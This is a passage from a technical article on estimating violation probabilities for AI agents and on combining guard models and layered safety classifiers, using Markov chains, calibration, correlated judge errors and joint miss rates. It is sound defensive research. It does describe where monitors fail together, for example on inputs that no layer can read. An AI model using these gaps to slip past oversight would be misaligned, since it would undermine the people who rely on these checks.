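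The remaining false alarms occur instead because AgentDojo's records contain no approvals, so the rule reduces to "never take a risky action". In the banking tasks, where legitimate users often move money, the rule flagged 79.2% of harmless runs. Better detectors wouldn't help, because the records lack the necessary information.

Records can also omit events or list them in the wrong order. In *A Formal Framework for Noisy Runtime Verification*, Ferguson, Logan and Standefer (2026) explain that research on this problem mostly classifies which rules a monitor can still check. For example, swapping two events doesn't change the verdict on "never send data out", but it can reverse the verdict on the approval rule. Developers can use this classification to decide which rules to avoid, but it doesn't provide a violation probability.

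### Modelling the run as a Markov chain

Instead of assuming independence, developers can estimate how likely each kind of step is to follow another. A Markov chain has a set of states and a fixed probability for each move between them, which depends only on the current state. For the approval rule, suppose 400 recorded runs contain 1,000 moves from Waiting:

| Next state | Moves | Probability |
|---|---|---|
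| Waiting | 600 | 0.60 |
| Approved | 200 | 0.20 |
| Violated | 50 | 0.05 |
| End of run | 150 | 0.15 |

Let x be the probability that a run in Waiting eventually breaks the rule. The run can break the rule at the next step, with probability 0.05, or stay in Waiting, with probability 0.6, and face the same probability x again. So x = 0.05 + 0.6x, which gives x = 0.125. Probabilistic model checking software solves such equations for chains with many states.

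*ProbGuard* (Wang, Poskitt and colleagues, 2025) uses this method to predict when household agents and autonomous vehicles will become unsafe. Its states are combinations of facts, such as whether the stove is on and whether the agent is in the kitchen. In one example, the agent turned on the stove in 31 of 184 moves from the state "in the kitchen, stove off", so the model gives that move a probability of about 17%. The method adds a small constant to the count of every possible move so that unobserved moves don't get a probability of zero.

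ProbGuard intervenes when the probability of staying safe falls below a threshold. In the household tests, prompting the agent again at that point reduced unsafe behaviour by 65% and kept task completion at 80% of its original level. This shows that the warnings were useful, but it doesn't show that the predicted probabilities were accurate.

### PrefixGuard's predictions

Huang, Hu and colleagues (2026) compared probabilities from model checking with observed violation rates in *PrefixGuard*. PrefixGuard learns from completed runs to warn when an agent is likely to fail. It sorts steps into 16 or 32 event types, depending on the benchmark, and builds an automaton whose states group histories with similar risks. For this comparison, the researchers labelled event types by hand as "read", "write" and so on, wrote six LTLf rules about them, and converted each rule into a monitor automaton with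 two to four states.

They combined the two automata, so that each state of the Markov chain recorded both PrefixGuard's learned state and the rule's state. To fit the transition probabilities, they replayed a set of calibration runs and counted the moves. A model checker then computed the probability of reaching the rule's violated state. The test set had 1,083 customer-service runs from τ²-Bench and 3,440 command-line runs from TerminalBench:

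| Rule | Model-checked | Observed |
|---|---|---|
| **τ²-Bench** | | |
| No write before a detail lookup | 18.7% | 17.8% |
| No two writes without a read in between | 15.2% | 16.1% |
| Never three writes in a row | 3.6% | 4.7% |
| **TerminalBench** | | |
| Never two format warnings in a row | 12.8% | 13.9% |
| At most two format warnings in total | 10.4% | 11.4% |
| No completion claim before verification | 8.3% | 8.5% |

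The differences are only 0.2 to 1.1 percentage points, but they are weaker evidence for the Markov chain than they seem because, as Huang and colleagues point out, the model matches the violation rate in the calibration runs by construction. In the example above, 50 of the 400 runs broke the rule, and 50/400 is 0.125, exactly the solution of the equation. Counting violations in the calibration runs would therefore have predicted the test rates equally well. The close match mainly shows that the calibration and test runs were similar.

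The chain is more useful for a run in progress. In one of PrefixGuard's learned states, the estimated probability of failing within three steps was 13.8%. Adding the state of the rule "no two writes without a read in between" split this into three estimates:

| State of the rule | Probability of failing within three steps |
|---|---|
| Ready for a write | 9.8% |
| Awaiting a read | 15.8% |
| Already violated | 30.8% |

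The learned state alone left out relevant history, so a chain built only on such states would have given all three groups the same risk. Including the rule's state raised the area under the precision-recall curve from 0.457 to 0.510 on τ²-Bench. On TerminalBench, adding the rule about consecutive warnings barely changed this area (0.179 to 0.181).

The event labels were also coarse. In one recorded violation of the same τ²-Bench rule, the two "writes" were restarting a phone and checking whether it could send picture messages. The check changed nothing on the phone. A model can therefore predict the rate of recorded violations accurately even if some are labelling errors.

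### Language models as labellers

A language model can label the propositions at each step and leave the temporal reasoning to a monitor. Alamdari, Klassen and McIlraith (2026), in *Formal Methods Meet LLMs*, compared this approach with asking a model to read the whole log and judge the rules itself. They tested six labelling models, from Qwen-7B to Gemini 2.5 Pro, in three simulated environments:

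| Environment | Accuracy per label |
|---|---|
| Trucks (delivering packages) | 77% to 79% |
| TextWorld (cooking) | 87% to 99% |
| ScienceWorld (using a thermometer) | 98% to 99% |

Even with a small labelling model, the monitor matched or beat the F1 scores of the largest models acting as judges. F1 combines the share of flagged violations that are real with the share of real violations that are flagged. Giving the judges correct labels for every step didn't reliably improve their scores, which suggests that they struggled both to recognise events and to track their order.

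A second experiment tested this directly with random events and rules such as "A happens, and B happens later". Smaller models made more mistakes once about ten steps separated A and B, and their accuracy fell almost to chance as the gap grew towards 1,000 steps. Frontier models handled this rule well but did worse on a more complex one with 16 alternative sequences. The models in the first comparison date from 2024 and 2025, so newer ones may be better judges.

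Alamdari and colleagues prove that the monitor's "violated" and "satisfied" verdicts are always correct if the labels are perfect. With imperfect labels, high accuracy doesn't determine how likely a flagged run is to contain a violation. Suppose that 10 of 1,000 runs break the rule "never send data out", and that the monitor flags all ten. Each run has 100 steps, and in the other 990 runs the labeller wrongly reports "sends data" at 1% of steps:

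| | Errors independent | Errors all in the same runs |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless runs flagged | about 628 | about 10 |
| Chance that a flagged run is a real violation | 1.6% | 50% |

The labeller is about 99% accurate in both columns. Accuracy also counts false alarms and misses together, although they affect the verdict differently. If the agent rarely sends data, a labeller that always answers "no" is highly accurate, just as a detector that always outputs 0 has a low ECE when violations are rare.

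The effect of a labelling error also depends on when it occurs. Under the approval rule, a false "sends data" label counts as a violation before approval but has no effect afterwards. Because one wrong label can mark a rule as permanently violated, Alamdari and colleagues' comparison used a monitor that resets after each verdict. Resetting limits the effect of a wrong label, but the verdict is still not a probability.

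### Calibrating each step or the whole run

A system deciding whether to allow the next step needs calibrated scores for individual steps. For the approval rule, the scores should be calibrated on the steps where the automaton is in Waiting, since only those steps can break the rule. Labels for individual propositions can also be reused in other rules. However, the guarantee applies to the violation rate among steps, not among whole runs. If a system allows every step with a calibrated score of at most 0.01, at most 1% of the allowed steps are violations, but every 100-step run could still contain one. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 38 studies and found that the guarantees of runtime monitors similarly covered only single steps or short horizons.

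To report the probability that a whole run broke the rule, developers should calibrate a score for the run, such as the automaton's final violation probability or the highest score of any step. Reviewers label each run once, and a correction fitted to those labels accounts for the average effect of dependence and repeated misreadings, as it does with whole-rule labels for single messages. The main drawback is the amount of data needed, because 300 labelled runs provide only 300 cases even if they contain 30,000 steps. The correction may also fail for runs of a different length, because small scores add up over more steps in longer runs. Developers can include the number of steps in the regression to account for this.

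PrefixGuard takes the highest risk score from each successful calibration run and sets its alarm threshold so that at most about 10% of these runs exceed it. Dependence between steps doesn't affect this method, because each run contributes only one number. On τ²-Bench, PrefixGuard's automaton raised false alarms in 5.5% to 10.2% of successful test runs, depending on how far ahead it was predicting failure.

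On WebArena, a benchmark of browser tasks, the same method raised no alarms. The automaton had only a few distinct risk scores, and on average 23% of successful calibration runs reached the highest one, so any threshold low enough to raise an alarm would have exceeded the 10% limit on false alarms. A run-level score needs enough distinct values to separate runs. Even then, a limit on false alarms doesn't give the probability of a violation, because estimating that also requires labelled violations.

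Developers who use both methods should fit the run-level correction on runs that the step-level monitor did not interrupt. If the monitor stops a run at step 30, nobody can observe whether the agent would have broken the rule at step 60. Counting that run as harmless would make the corrected probabilities too low for an agent that runs without interruption.

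## Several detectors of the same violation

Companies often run two or more guard models on the same message, and each scores whether the message breaks the same rule. Suppose that 10% of messages break the rule and that two calibrated detectors both give a message a score of 0.8. If they rely on the same evidence, the second score adds nothing, and the probability of a violation is 0.8. If their evidence is independent given whether the message breaks the rule, the probability is 0.993.

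### Multiplying likelihood ratios

The 0.993 is easiest to derive with odds. A base rate of 0.1 means odds of 1 to 9, and a score of 0.8 means odds of 4 to 1, so one detector's score multiplies the odds by 36. This factor is the likelihood ratio: a score of 0.8 is 36 times as common among violations as among harmless messages. With independent evidence, the other detector's score multiplies the odds by another 36:

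1/9 × 36 × 36 = 144, and 144/145 ≈ 0.993

Counting messages gives the same answer. Suppose each detector gives 0.8 to 72% of violations and 2% of harmless messages, and 0.031 to all the others. If 10,000 of 100,000 messages are violations, each detector gives 0.8 to 7,200 violations and 1,800 harmless messages. It is calibrated, because 80% of the messages it scores 0.8 are violations, and about 3.1% of the rest are. The middle column below assumes independent evidence. The last column assumes that the same harmless phrases trigger both detectors, so their 1,800 false alarms are the same messages, while each detector catches some violations that the other misses.

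| Scores | Violations, independent evidence | Violations, shared false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Both 0.8 | 5,184 of 5,220 (0.993) | 4,800 of 6,600 (0.727) |
| One 0.8, one 0.031 | 4,032 of 7,560 (0.533) | 4,800 of 4,800 (1) |
| Both 0.031 | 784 of 87,220 (0.009) | 400 of 88,600 (0.005) |

When detectors share false alarms, two high scores are weaker evidence of a violation than one, so the correct probability can even be below 0.8. Calibration alone isn't enough to determine which column applies, just as it wasn't enough to determine what two forecasts of 1/2 meant for the weather.

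Two detector scores of 0.8 for the same violation are two estimates of the probability of one event, so combining them as 1 − 0.2² = 0.96 is a mistake. That formula gives the probability that at least one of two independent events happens when each has a probability of 0.8. If ten uninformative detectors all output the base rate of 0.1, the combined probability should still be 0.1. Multiplying likelihood ratios gives this result because each ratio is 1, but the mistaken method gives 1 − 0.9¹⁰ = 0.65.

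The base rate also determines whether a score is evidence for or against a violation. In an example from Satopää's *Combining Information from Multiple Forecasters* (2017), one doctor reads a patient's MRI scan, another reads a blood test, and both put the chance that the patient is healthy at 0.9. Satopää argues that someone who saw both results would be more than 90% confident that the patient is healthy. That is right if fewer than 90% of such patients are healthy. If 95% are healthy, each result is mild evidence of illness, and with independent evidence the combined probability of health is only about 0.81.

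### How independent language-model judges are

Guard models often learn from similar data, so they are likely to make some of the same mistakes. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) measured shared mistakes among nine language models from seven companies. The models judged whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. Kohli counted a judgement as an error if it differed from the majority view of 100 human annotators.

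The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.39. A standard formula from survey sampling converts this into an effective number of independent judges, where n is the number of judges and ρ is the average correlation:

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ) = 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) ≈ 2.2

All nine models agreed on 319 of the 1,000 items, and they were wrong on 9.1% of those. If their errors had been independent, they would have been wrong on about 0.02%. Choosing models from different companies helped little, since each of the three most correlated pairs combined models from different companies. Asking the models to reason in writing first raised the correlation to 0.46.

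Kohli deliberately included many items on which people disagree, which could make the models' errors look more alike than they would on clear cases. But the effective number was only 2.7 on items where at least 80% of annotators agreed, and 2.0 on a different task, choosing the better of two chatbot responses. These weren't safety classifiers, so the exact numbers may not carry over, but the results make independence a poor default assumption for guard models built on similar language models.

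### Averaging

The most common way to combine several probabilities for one event is a linear pool, which averages them with equal or unequal weights. Ranjan and Gneiting (2010) proved in *Combining probability forecasts* that if the forecasts are calibrated and sometimes differ, any weighted average that gives weight to more than one of them is uncalibrated. The average is also underconfident, meaning it tends to stay too close to the base rate.

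For two detectors with equal weights, the proof is short. Let Y be 1 for a violation and 0 otherwise, let p and q be the scores, and let m be their average. Among messages with a score of p, Y averages p, so the mean of pY equals the mean of p². The same holds for q. Therefore:

- mean of mY = ½ × (mean of p² + mean of q²)
- mean of m² = ½ × (mean of p² + mean of q²) − ¼ × mean of (p − q)²

If m were calibrated, these two lines would be equal. They differ by a quarter of the mean squared disagreement, so m is calibrated only if the detectors always agree. The sign of the difference implies that the violation rate tends to be above m where m is high and below m where m is low.

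*A Kernel Score Perspective on Forecast Disagreement and the Linear Pool* (Krüger, 2026) extends this result to many other kinds of forecast. It also shows that the average of two detectors' scores has a lower Brier error than the mean of their Brier errors, by the same quarter of the mean squared disagreement. So the more the detectors disagree, the more averaging improves on their mean error, and the more underconfident the average becomes. The average can still be less accurate than the better detector.

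Satopää explains that an average is underconfident because it gives too little weight to evidence that only one forecaster has. It gives the right weight to evidence that every forecaster has, so averaging works well when the forecasters see much the same evidence. This may be true of guard models that read the same message.

The theorem also assumes calibrated detectors, but guard models are often overconfident. As Gneiting and Ranjan (2011) point out in *Combining Predictive Distributions*, averaging can then help because it pulls scores towards the middle, which offsets the overconfidence. Suppose that half of all cases are violations and that two guards with independent errors are each right 90% of the time, but always output 0.99 or 0.01. Each guard's score is off by 0.09. When the guards agree, they are right in 98.8% of cases, so an average of 0.99 is almost correct. When they disagree,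 the average is 0.5, which is exactly correct. But if the guards always made the same mistakes, the average would be as overconfident as each guard.

Simple averages also have a good practical record. *Forecast combinations* (Wang, Hyndman and colleagues, 2022) reviews 50 years of research, mostly on forecasts of quantities such as economic growth, and describes a "forecast combination puzzle" in which simple averages often beat weighting schemes that should be better in theory. One reason is that the estimated weights contain errors. *Bayesian Ensembles of Binary-Event Forecasts* (Lichtendahl, Grushka-Cockayne and colleagues, 2017) quotes a similar finding from 1993 for yes-or-no events. These comparisons mainly concern accuracy, though, and an average can be accurate without being calibrated.

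### Correcting the average

Since an average of calibrated scores is underconfident, one correction is to make it more extreme. Satopää reports that this improved the accuracy of average forecasts in the Good Judgment Project, a forecasting tournament on world events. The project pushed forecasts away from 0.5, but this can move the average in the wrong direction when violations are rare. With independent evidence, messages with scores of 0.8 and 0.031 have an average score of 0.415 and a violation probability of 0.533, so the average should be raised, but pushing it away from 0.5 would lower it.

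Ranjan and Gneiting propose the beta-transformed linear pool, which is more flexible. It passes the weighted average of the detectors' probabilities through the cumulative distribution function of a beta distribution, an increasing curve from 0 to 1 with two parameters, α and β. If both are 1, the average doesn't change. If both are above 1, the curve pushes the average away from a point between 0 and 1. That point is 0.5 when α and β are equal and moves when they differ. Developers fit α, β and the detectors' weights to labelled cases.

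For the example with independent evidence, α = 2 and β = 3 already work fairly well:

| Scores | Average | Beta-transformed | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both 0.8 | 0.80 | 0.97 | 0.993 |
| One 0.8, one 0.031 | 0.415 | 0.55 | 0.533 |
| Both 0.031 | 0.031 | 0.005 | 0.009 |

Gneiting and Ranjan tested a version of the method on eight forecasts of the daily maximum temperature at Seattle-Tacoma Airport. On 559 test days, a weighted average scored better than any individual forecast, and the beta-transformed pool scored better still. They add that when training data are scarce, the plain average may be better because it has fewer parameters to estimate.

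Like any correction to a combined score, the transformation can't distinguish messages with the same average, such as one scored 0.8 and 0.2 and another scored 0.5 and 0.5.

### A learned combiner

A logistic regression keeps the scores separate. It converts each score into log-odds, ln(s / (1 − s)), and fits a weight for each detector and a constant b:

log-odds of a violation = b + w₁ × (log-odds of s₁) + w₂ × (log-odds of s₂)

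The labels must show whether each message broke the rule, and no detector can have been trained on those messages. A detector may have memorised its training cases, so it would look more reliable on them than it is and get too much weight. Scores of exactly 0 or 1 have infinite log-odds, so developers need to limit them first, for example to between 0.001 and 0.999.

Multiplying likelihood ratios is the special case in which both weights are 1 and b removes the base rate that the scores would otherwise count twice. If the detectors are partly redundant, the fitted weights are smaller. A simple model shows by how much. Suppose the two detectors are equally good and their evidence follows normal distributions with a correlation of ρ, both among violations and among harmless messages. The best weight for each is then 1/(1 + ρ). At a base rate of 0.1, this gives:

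| Correlation ρ | Each weight | Constant b | Result for two scores of 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (independent) | 1 | 2.20 | 0.993 |
| 0.5 | 0.67 | 0.73 | 0.93 |
| 1 (same evidence) | 0.5 | 0 | 0.80 |

With n such detectors, the weights add up to n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ), the formula for the effective number of judges. If nine detectors with a correlation of 0.391 all output 0.8, the chance that the message is harmless is about 1 in 275. Treating them as independent would put the chance at about 1 in 11 trillion.

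Fitting doesn't always divide the weight equally among redundant detectors. Two of the eight temperature forecasts that Gneiting and Ranjan combined came from the same institution and were highly correlated. The less accurate one received a weight of zero, though the weights were fitted for averaging rather than logistic regression.

*Two Heads Are Better Than One* (Peng, Luo and colleagues, 2026) tested learned weights on language models that forecast world events. The researchers put 70 forecasters into 16 overlapping comparison groups and asked whether two weaker models could match the strongest one in their group. With learned linear weights, at least one pair did so in 11 groups, and the improved forecasts were generally well calibrated. Each group had about 70 candidate pairs, so luck may explain part of the best pair's lead. Adding more models didn't consistently help.

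Peng and colleagues also tried a log-odds version, but their formula has no constant b, which can make the combined probability too low when violations are rare. If both weights are 1 and two detectors each output the base rate of 0.1, the combined probability is 0.012, even though neither has found evidence for or against a violation.

### When weighted log-odds are too simple

A logistic regression of this form can't represent the example with shared false alarms. In that example, a violation is certain when only one detector scores high, but its probability is 0.727 when both do. If the weights are positive, a second high score can only raise the predicted probability. The regression needs an interaction term between the two scores, with a negative weight.

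*Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models* (Balasubramanian, Podkopaev and Kasiviswanathan, 2026) shows when such terms are necessary for yes-or-no votes. In its model, each pair of judges has a coupling, which measures how strongly the two tend to vote together. If the couplings are the same for violations and harmless cases, a weighted sum of the votes is enough, as long as the weights account for the dependence. Otherwise, the best rule also needs a term for each pair.

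In the most extreme example from Balasubramanian and colleagues, each judge votes "yes" half the time whatever the true label, but the judges tend to agree with each other only when the label is "yes". No single vote is informative, so a method that assumes independence always returns the base rate. But with enough judges, the amount of agreement reveals the label almost perfectly. Balasubramanian and colleagues also tested their method with six language models on three real tasks, including judging toxicity, and it did better than standard methods that assume independence.

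Pair terms require much more data. A common rule of thumb is to have at least ten positive cases for each fitted number. A model with two detectors has three fitted numbers (two weights and a constant), so it needs at least 30 violations, or about 3,000 randomly chosen messages at a base rate of 1%. A model with nine detectors and a term for every pair has 46 fitted numbers, so it needs about 46,000 messages. Developers can reduce the labelling by adding known violations from other sources and then correcting the constant b for the true base rate, but only if those violations resemble the ones in real traffic.

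With few positive cases, flexible combiners tend to fit noise. *Real-time Secondary Crash Likelihood Prediction Excluding Post Primary Crash Features* (2026) combined six models that predict whether a road crash will lead to another. In one comparison, logistic regression and a plain average both had an area under the ROC curve (which measures only ranking) of 0.657, while XGBoost, a flexible method based on decision trees, had 0.619. *Leak-Free Cross-Validated Stacking with Per-Architecture Calibration for Sand-Boil Segmentation in Earthen Levees* (2026) found a similar pattern when combining image models that detect leaks in levees. Logistic regression matched the plain average, and most flexible combiners did worse with the smaller of two training designs.

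### Voting and taking the maximum

Voting turns each score into a "yes" or "no" and decides by majority. The share of "yes" votes isn't a probability. In Kohli's main test, for example, a unanimous verdict was right 90.9% of the time, not 100%. Voting also discards information, because scores of 0.51 and 0.99 both count as one "yes".

A weighted vote can give more influence to better judges. *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model* shows that if errors are independent, the best weight for a judge with accuracy p is ln(p / (1 − p)). This is 2.20 at 90% accuracy and 0.41 at 60%, so one judge with 90% accuracy outvotes five with 60%.

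When errors are correlated, reweighting may improve accuracy very little. In Kohli's main test, weighting the judges by accuracy raised the panel's accuracy from 72.0% to 72.2%, whereas a panel of independent judges with the same individual error rates would have reached about 94%. The best single judge scored 71.8% on that test and beat the panel on the other three by 2.5 to 6.5 percentage points. However, identifying the best judge requires labels, unlike taking a plain vote.

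Taking the maximum means blocking a message if any detector's score exceeds a threshold. When detectors score different violations, the probability that at least one violation has occurred is no lower than the highest score. But the highest score can be too high when all the detectors score the same violation, because it may come from a detector that has raised a false alarm.

In the example with independent evidence, 12,780 messages have a maximum score of 0.8, and 9,216 of them (72%) are violations. With ten such detectors, almost every violation would get at least one score of 0.8, but so would 18% of harmless messages. Only 38% of messages with a maximum score of 0.8 would then be violations, even though every detector is calibrated.

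The maximum can still be useful for ranking. In the study of road crashes, it ranked cases almost as well as the average did (0.654 compared with 0.657). Developers can turn a maximum or a vote count into a probability by recalibrating it on labelled messages, as with any other combined score. They have to repeat this whenever they add or remove a detector, because the same score then corresponds to a different probability.

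## What a stack of safety classifiers is worth

A stack needs no combined score, because each classifier applies its own threshold and any one can block a message. The stack misses a violation only if every classifier misses it, but it raises a false alarm if any classifier does. As long as the classifiers don't affect each other, adding one can never increase the misses or reduce the false alarms. The new classifier helps only to the extent that it catches violations the others miss.

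### Joint misses

The usual estimate of a stack's miss rate is the product of its classifiers' miss rates, so two classifiers that each miss 10% of violations should miss 1% together. The book *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) includes a short program that does this calculation for a stack of safeguards, but it warns that the product is wrong when layers fail on the same inputs. For example, if the classifier that checks requests can't parse transliterated Telugu, the one that checks responses can't either.

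The correlation between two classifiers' misses, φ, is 0 if they miss violations independently and 1 if they miss exactly the same ones. With miss rates m₁ and m₂, the covariance formula for "A and B" becomes:

joint miss rate = m₁m₂ + φ × √(m₁(1 − m₁) × m₂(1 − m₂))

For two equally good classifiers, this gives:

| φ | Each misses 10% | Each misses 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 0.01% |
| 0.1 | 1.9% | 0.11% |
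| 0.4 | 4.6% | 0.41% |
| 1 | 10% | 1% |

The better the classifiers, the larger the relative error a small correlation causes in the product. At φ = 0.1, the product is too low by a factor of about 2 in the middle column and 11 in the last.

The joint miss rate can't exceed the lower of the two miss rates, and this limits φ. If m₁ is the lower rate, the highest possible correlation is:

φ_max = √(m₁(1 − m₂) / (m₂(1 − m₁)))

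For miss rates of 5% and 20%, φ_max, the highest possible correlation between the two classifiers' misses, is 0.46. At this seemingly moderate correlation, the weaker classifier catches nothing that the better one misses.

With more than two classifiers, it can be easier to consider what would make all of them miss the same violation. *SAGE* (Eslamimehr, 2026) assumes that this happens for at most a fraction γ of violations, and that the classifiers otherwise miss independently. The joint miss rate is then at most γ + (1 − γ) × (the product of the miss rates). Suppose that 2% of violations are in a language that no classifier can read, and that each classifier misses 10% of the rest. Two classifiers together miss up to 3.0%, and three miss up to 2.1%. Adding more classifiers can't bring the bound below 2% unless one of them can read the language.

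### Multiplication-equivalent layers

Yang (2026), in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, converts a joint miss rate into a number of layers. The question is how many independent classifiers of typical quality would miss as few violations as the real stack does. If g is the geometric mean of the miss rates (for two classifiers, the square root of their product), the answer is:

n_mult = ln(joint miss rate) / ln(g)

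Two classifiers that each miss 10% of violations are worth two independent layers if 1% of violations get past both, 1.3 layers if 5% do, and one layer if 10% do.

When the miss rates differ, the value is above 1 even under total overlap. Classifiers that miss 5% and 20% also have a geometric mean miss rate of 10%. If the weaker one catches nothing that the stronger one misses, they miss 5% together, which again gives 1.3. Yang therefore reports each value with its floor, the value under total overlap. The floor is 1.0 for the equal pair and 1.3 for the unequal one, so a value of 1.3 shows that the second classifier helps only in the equal pair.

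This number measures independence, and a bad classifier can still be independent. For example, a program that blocks half of all messages at random would halve the misses of any partner, so the pair would score exactly 2, but it would also block half of all harmless messages.

Kohli's effective number of judges differs from the number of multiplication-equivalent layers because it depends on the average correlation, not the joint miss rate. If two classifiers each miss 10% of violations and both miss the same 5%, their correlation (φ) is 0.44. Kohli's formula then gives 1.38 effective judges, compared with 1.30 multiplication-equivalent layers.

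### False alarms

If ten classifiers each flag 1% of harmless messages, the Fréchet bounds for "or" put the stack's false-alarm rate between 1% and 10%. If the false alarms are independent, the rate is 9.6%, close to the worst case.

Suppose that 100 of 10,000 messages are violations. The stack then blocks between 99 and 990 harmless messages, and at the upper end at least nine in ten blocked messages are harmless. Correlated false alarms reduce the number of harmless messages blocked, so the ideal classifiers to combine catch different violations but raise false alarms on the same harmless messages. Developers have to measure correlation separately for violations and for harmless messages.

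Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, measured the cost for a stack of seven safeguards around Vicuna-7B, an older open-weight chatbot. They used 100 harmless prompts written as counterparts to harmful ones, and counted a false refusal whenever the user got no answer:

| | Harmless prompts refused |
|---|---|
| Vicuna without safeguards | 8% |
| The safeguard with the most refusals, alone | 39% |
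| At least one safeguard, each tested alone | 60% |
| Expected if the safeguards refused independently | 81% |
| All seven assembled | 83% |

The safeguards tended to refuse the same prompts, so the combined figure from the separate tests was 60% rather than 81%. But the assembled stack refused 83%, including 23 prompts that no safeguard had refused alone. Two safeguards that do more than block or pass a message together caused refusals that neither caused alone. One adds instructions to the chatbot's system prompt, and the other runs several altered copies of the user's prompt and goes by the majority of the responses.

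So a stack of classifiers that just inspect a message raises a false alarm only if some member does, but this rule can fail when members change what the chatbot or a later member sees. That 81% and 83% are close isn't evidence of independence either, because the extra refusals came from interaction. On another set of 400 harmless prompts, the separate tests gave 90% and the assembled stack refused 99.5%. Those prompts also came from a benchmark designed to provoke needless refusals, so the rates would probably be lower in ordinary traffic.

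### Rules and language-model judges

Yang's own measurements concern stacks that check an agent's actions, such as shell commands, before they run. The data were 1,119 actions labelled "allow", "warn" or "block", of which 560 should be blocked. The five layers were a set of 174 text patterns and four language models acting as judges (GPT-5.5 and Claude Haiku, Sonnet and Opus).

| Stack | Miss rates alone | Product | Measured together | n_mult |
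|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rules and Claude Opus | 13.4% and 10.5% | 1.4% | 1.3% (7 of 560) | 2.06 |
| Claude Haiku and Claude Opus | 10.5% and 10.5% | 1.1% | 5.2% (29 of 560) | 1.32 |

Multiplying the miss rates worked well for the rules and a judge, but for the two judges it gave a joint miss rate almost five times too low. Sampling error can't explain that gap, since the 95% interval for the two judges' joint miss rate runs from about 3.5% to 7.4%.

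The other pairs followed the same pattern, but the exact figures depend on what counts as a miss. A layer could also answer "review", which passes the action to a human. GPT-5.5 did this for 47 of the 560 dangerous actions. Its miss rate is 1.4% if "review" counts as a catch, as in the table above, and 9.8% if it counts as a miss. Five of Yang's conclusions reverse depending on this choice, and all five favour GPT-5.5 when "review" counts as a catch. A company with nobody to review the actions should count these verdicts as misses.

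Under that stricter definition, any two judges were worth 1.22 to 1.44 layers, and the rules paired with any one judge were worth 1.86 to 2.09. The median φ was 0.43 for pairs of judges and 0.01 for the rules paired with a judge. All four judges missed the same 19 actions (3.4%), but multiplying their miss rates predicts about 0.03% if their misses were independent. Adding the rules reduced the misses to two.

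As in Kohli's study, choosing judges from different companies helped little. Yang also tested a DeepSeek model on two of the three sets of actions. Pairing it with another judge was worth 1.26 to 1.34 layers, while pairing it with the rules was worth 1.83. On 246 harmless actions, however, the DeepSeek model and the rules each flagged 17 and had six in common, when about one would be expected if they were independent.

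### Better alone, no better in the stack

Four different stacks of three judges are possible. Yang counted how many of the actions missed by each stack an added layer would catch, then summed the four counts, again treating "review" as a miss:

| Added layer | Miss rate alone | Extra catches |
|---|---|---|
| The remaining judge | 13.3% on average | 22 |
| The rules | 13.9% | 86 |
| The rules plus a pack of cloud-security rules | 11.1% | 86 |
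| A simple list of 50 patterns | 85.7% | 9 |

The cloud pack reduced the rules' own misses by a fifth, but it caught nothing that any of the judge stacks had missed. On the set of actions where it helped most, the ones it newly caught were easy cases that all four judges had already caught.

It also made the rules look less independent of the judges. On that set, n_mult for the rules with each judge fell, for example from 2.05 to 1.88 with Opus, because the joint misses had become a larger share of the rules' remaining misses. The stacks missed exactly as many actions as before, so a fall in n_mult after an upgrade doesn't mean that the stack has become less safe. The result is a counterexample to choosing layers by their accuracy alone, but Yang tested only one rule pack, and others may well add more.

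The benefit of the low correlation between rules and judges is also limited. Yang developed the rules and took the actions from the same project. The rules were tuned on the first set of actions, and the developers added missing rules after seeing the cases in the second. The rules missed about 6% of violations in each of these sets, but 52.9% in the third, which covers cloud systems and similar topics that the rules weren't written for. Even if its errors are independent of its partner's, a layer that misses half of all violations lets through about half of those its partner misses. On the third set, stacks of the rules and a judge beat pairs of judges in only one of 12 comparisons, whereas on the second set they did significantly better in all 12.

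The data don't establish independence either. Yang specified in advance how close to independence the results had to be, and no pairing of the rules with a judge met that standard. So few actions got past both the rules and GPT-5.5 that the results for that pair were compatible with anything from a clear negative association to a strong positive one. When Yang ran the layers on 558 risky shell scripts from another team's benchmark, every layer missed most of them. On those scripts, the rules and a judge were only about halfway between total overlap and independence, though still closer to independence than the pairs of judges.

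### Changing the model

Yang compared existing systems, so the pairs differed in many ways at once. Bhardwaj and colleagues, whose linear programme gives guarantees from partial joint data, ran an experiment that changed only the second model. Two agents worked one after the other on 18,000 retail and financial tasks, and ordinary code checked whether each had followed the rules it was given. The first agent always ran Mistral Small 24B. The second ran the same model, a smaller model from the same company (Ministral 8B) or a model from another company (Google's Gemma 3 12B), with 6,000 tasks for each:

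| | Same model | Same company | Different company |
|---|---|---|---|
| First agent fails | 39.4% | 39.3% | 37.9% |
| Second agent fails | 37.2% | 50.8% | 36.9% |
| Both fail, if independent | 14.6% | 19.9% | 14.0% |
| Both fail, measured | 36.3% | 38.2% | 33.1% |
| φ | 0.92 | 0.75 | 0.82 |
| Highest possible φ | 0.95 | 0.79 | 0.98 |

Two copies of the same model both failed on 90% of the tasks where at least one failed. Failures were also strongly correlated in the other two conditions.

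Ministral fails much more often than Mistral Small, which lowers the highest φ that this same-company pair can have. This makes the model from another company look like a worse partner when judged by φ. As a fraction of each pair's maximum, φ is 0.94 for the same company and 0.84 for a different one. Bhardwaj and colleagues use the odds ratio instead, which doesn't have this problem. It multiplies the number of tasks where both models fail by the number where neither fails, then divides by the product of the two counts where only one fails. It equals 1 if the failures are independent. The odds ratio fell from about 780 for the same model to 130 for the same company and 110 for a different company. The drop from the same model to the same company was statistically clear and recurred in two other arrangements of agents. The difference between the same company and a different company was not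 consistent.

A practitioner may care more about the share of the first agent's failures that the second agent avoids. Calculated from the published counts, this share is 8% for a second copy of the same model, 3% for Ministral and 13% for Gemma. Ministral's figure is low partly because the model is weak, so a different model isn't necessarily a better second agent than another copy of the first.

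In this arrangement, the second agent received the first one's output, so the first agent may have passed on some of its failures. That can't fully explain the result, because failures were also strongly correlated in the arrangements where the agents worked separately. One of these also included two agents that ran the same model in every condition. Their correlation didn't change, so differences between the tasks are unlikely to have produced the result. The experiment shows that sharing a model increases joint failures, but the size of the effect may differ for safety classifiers, because these agents were doing business tasks with high failure rates.

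### Shared difficulty and shared mechanisms

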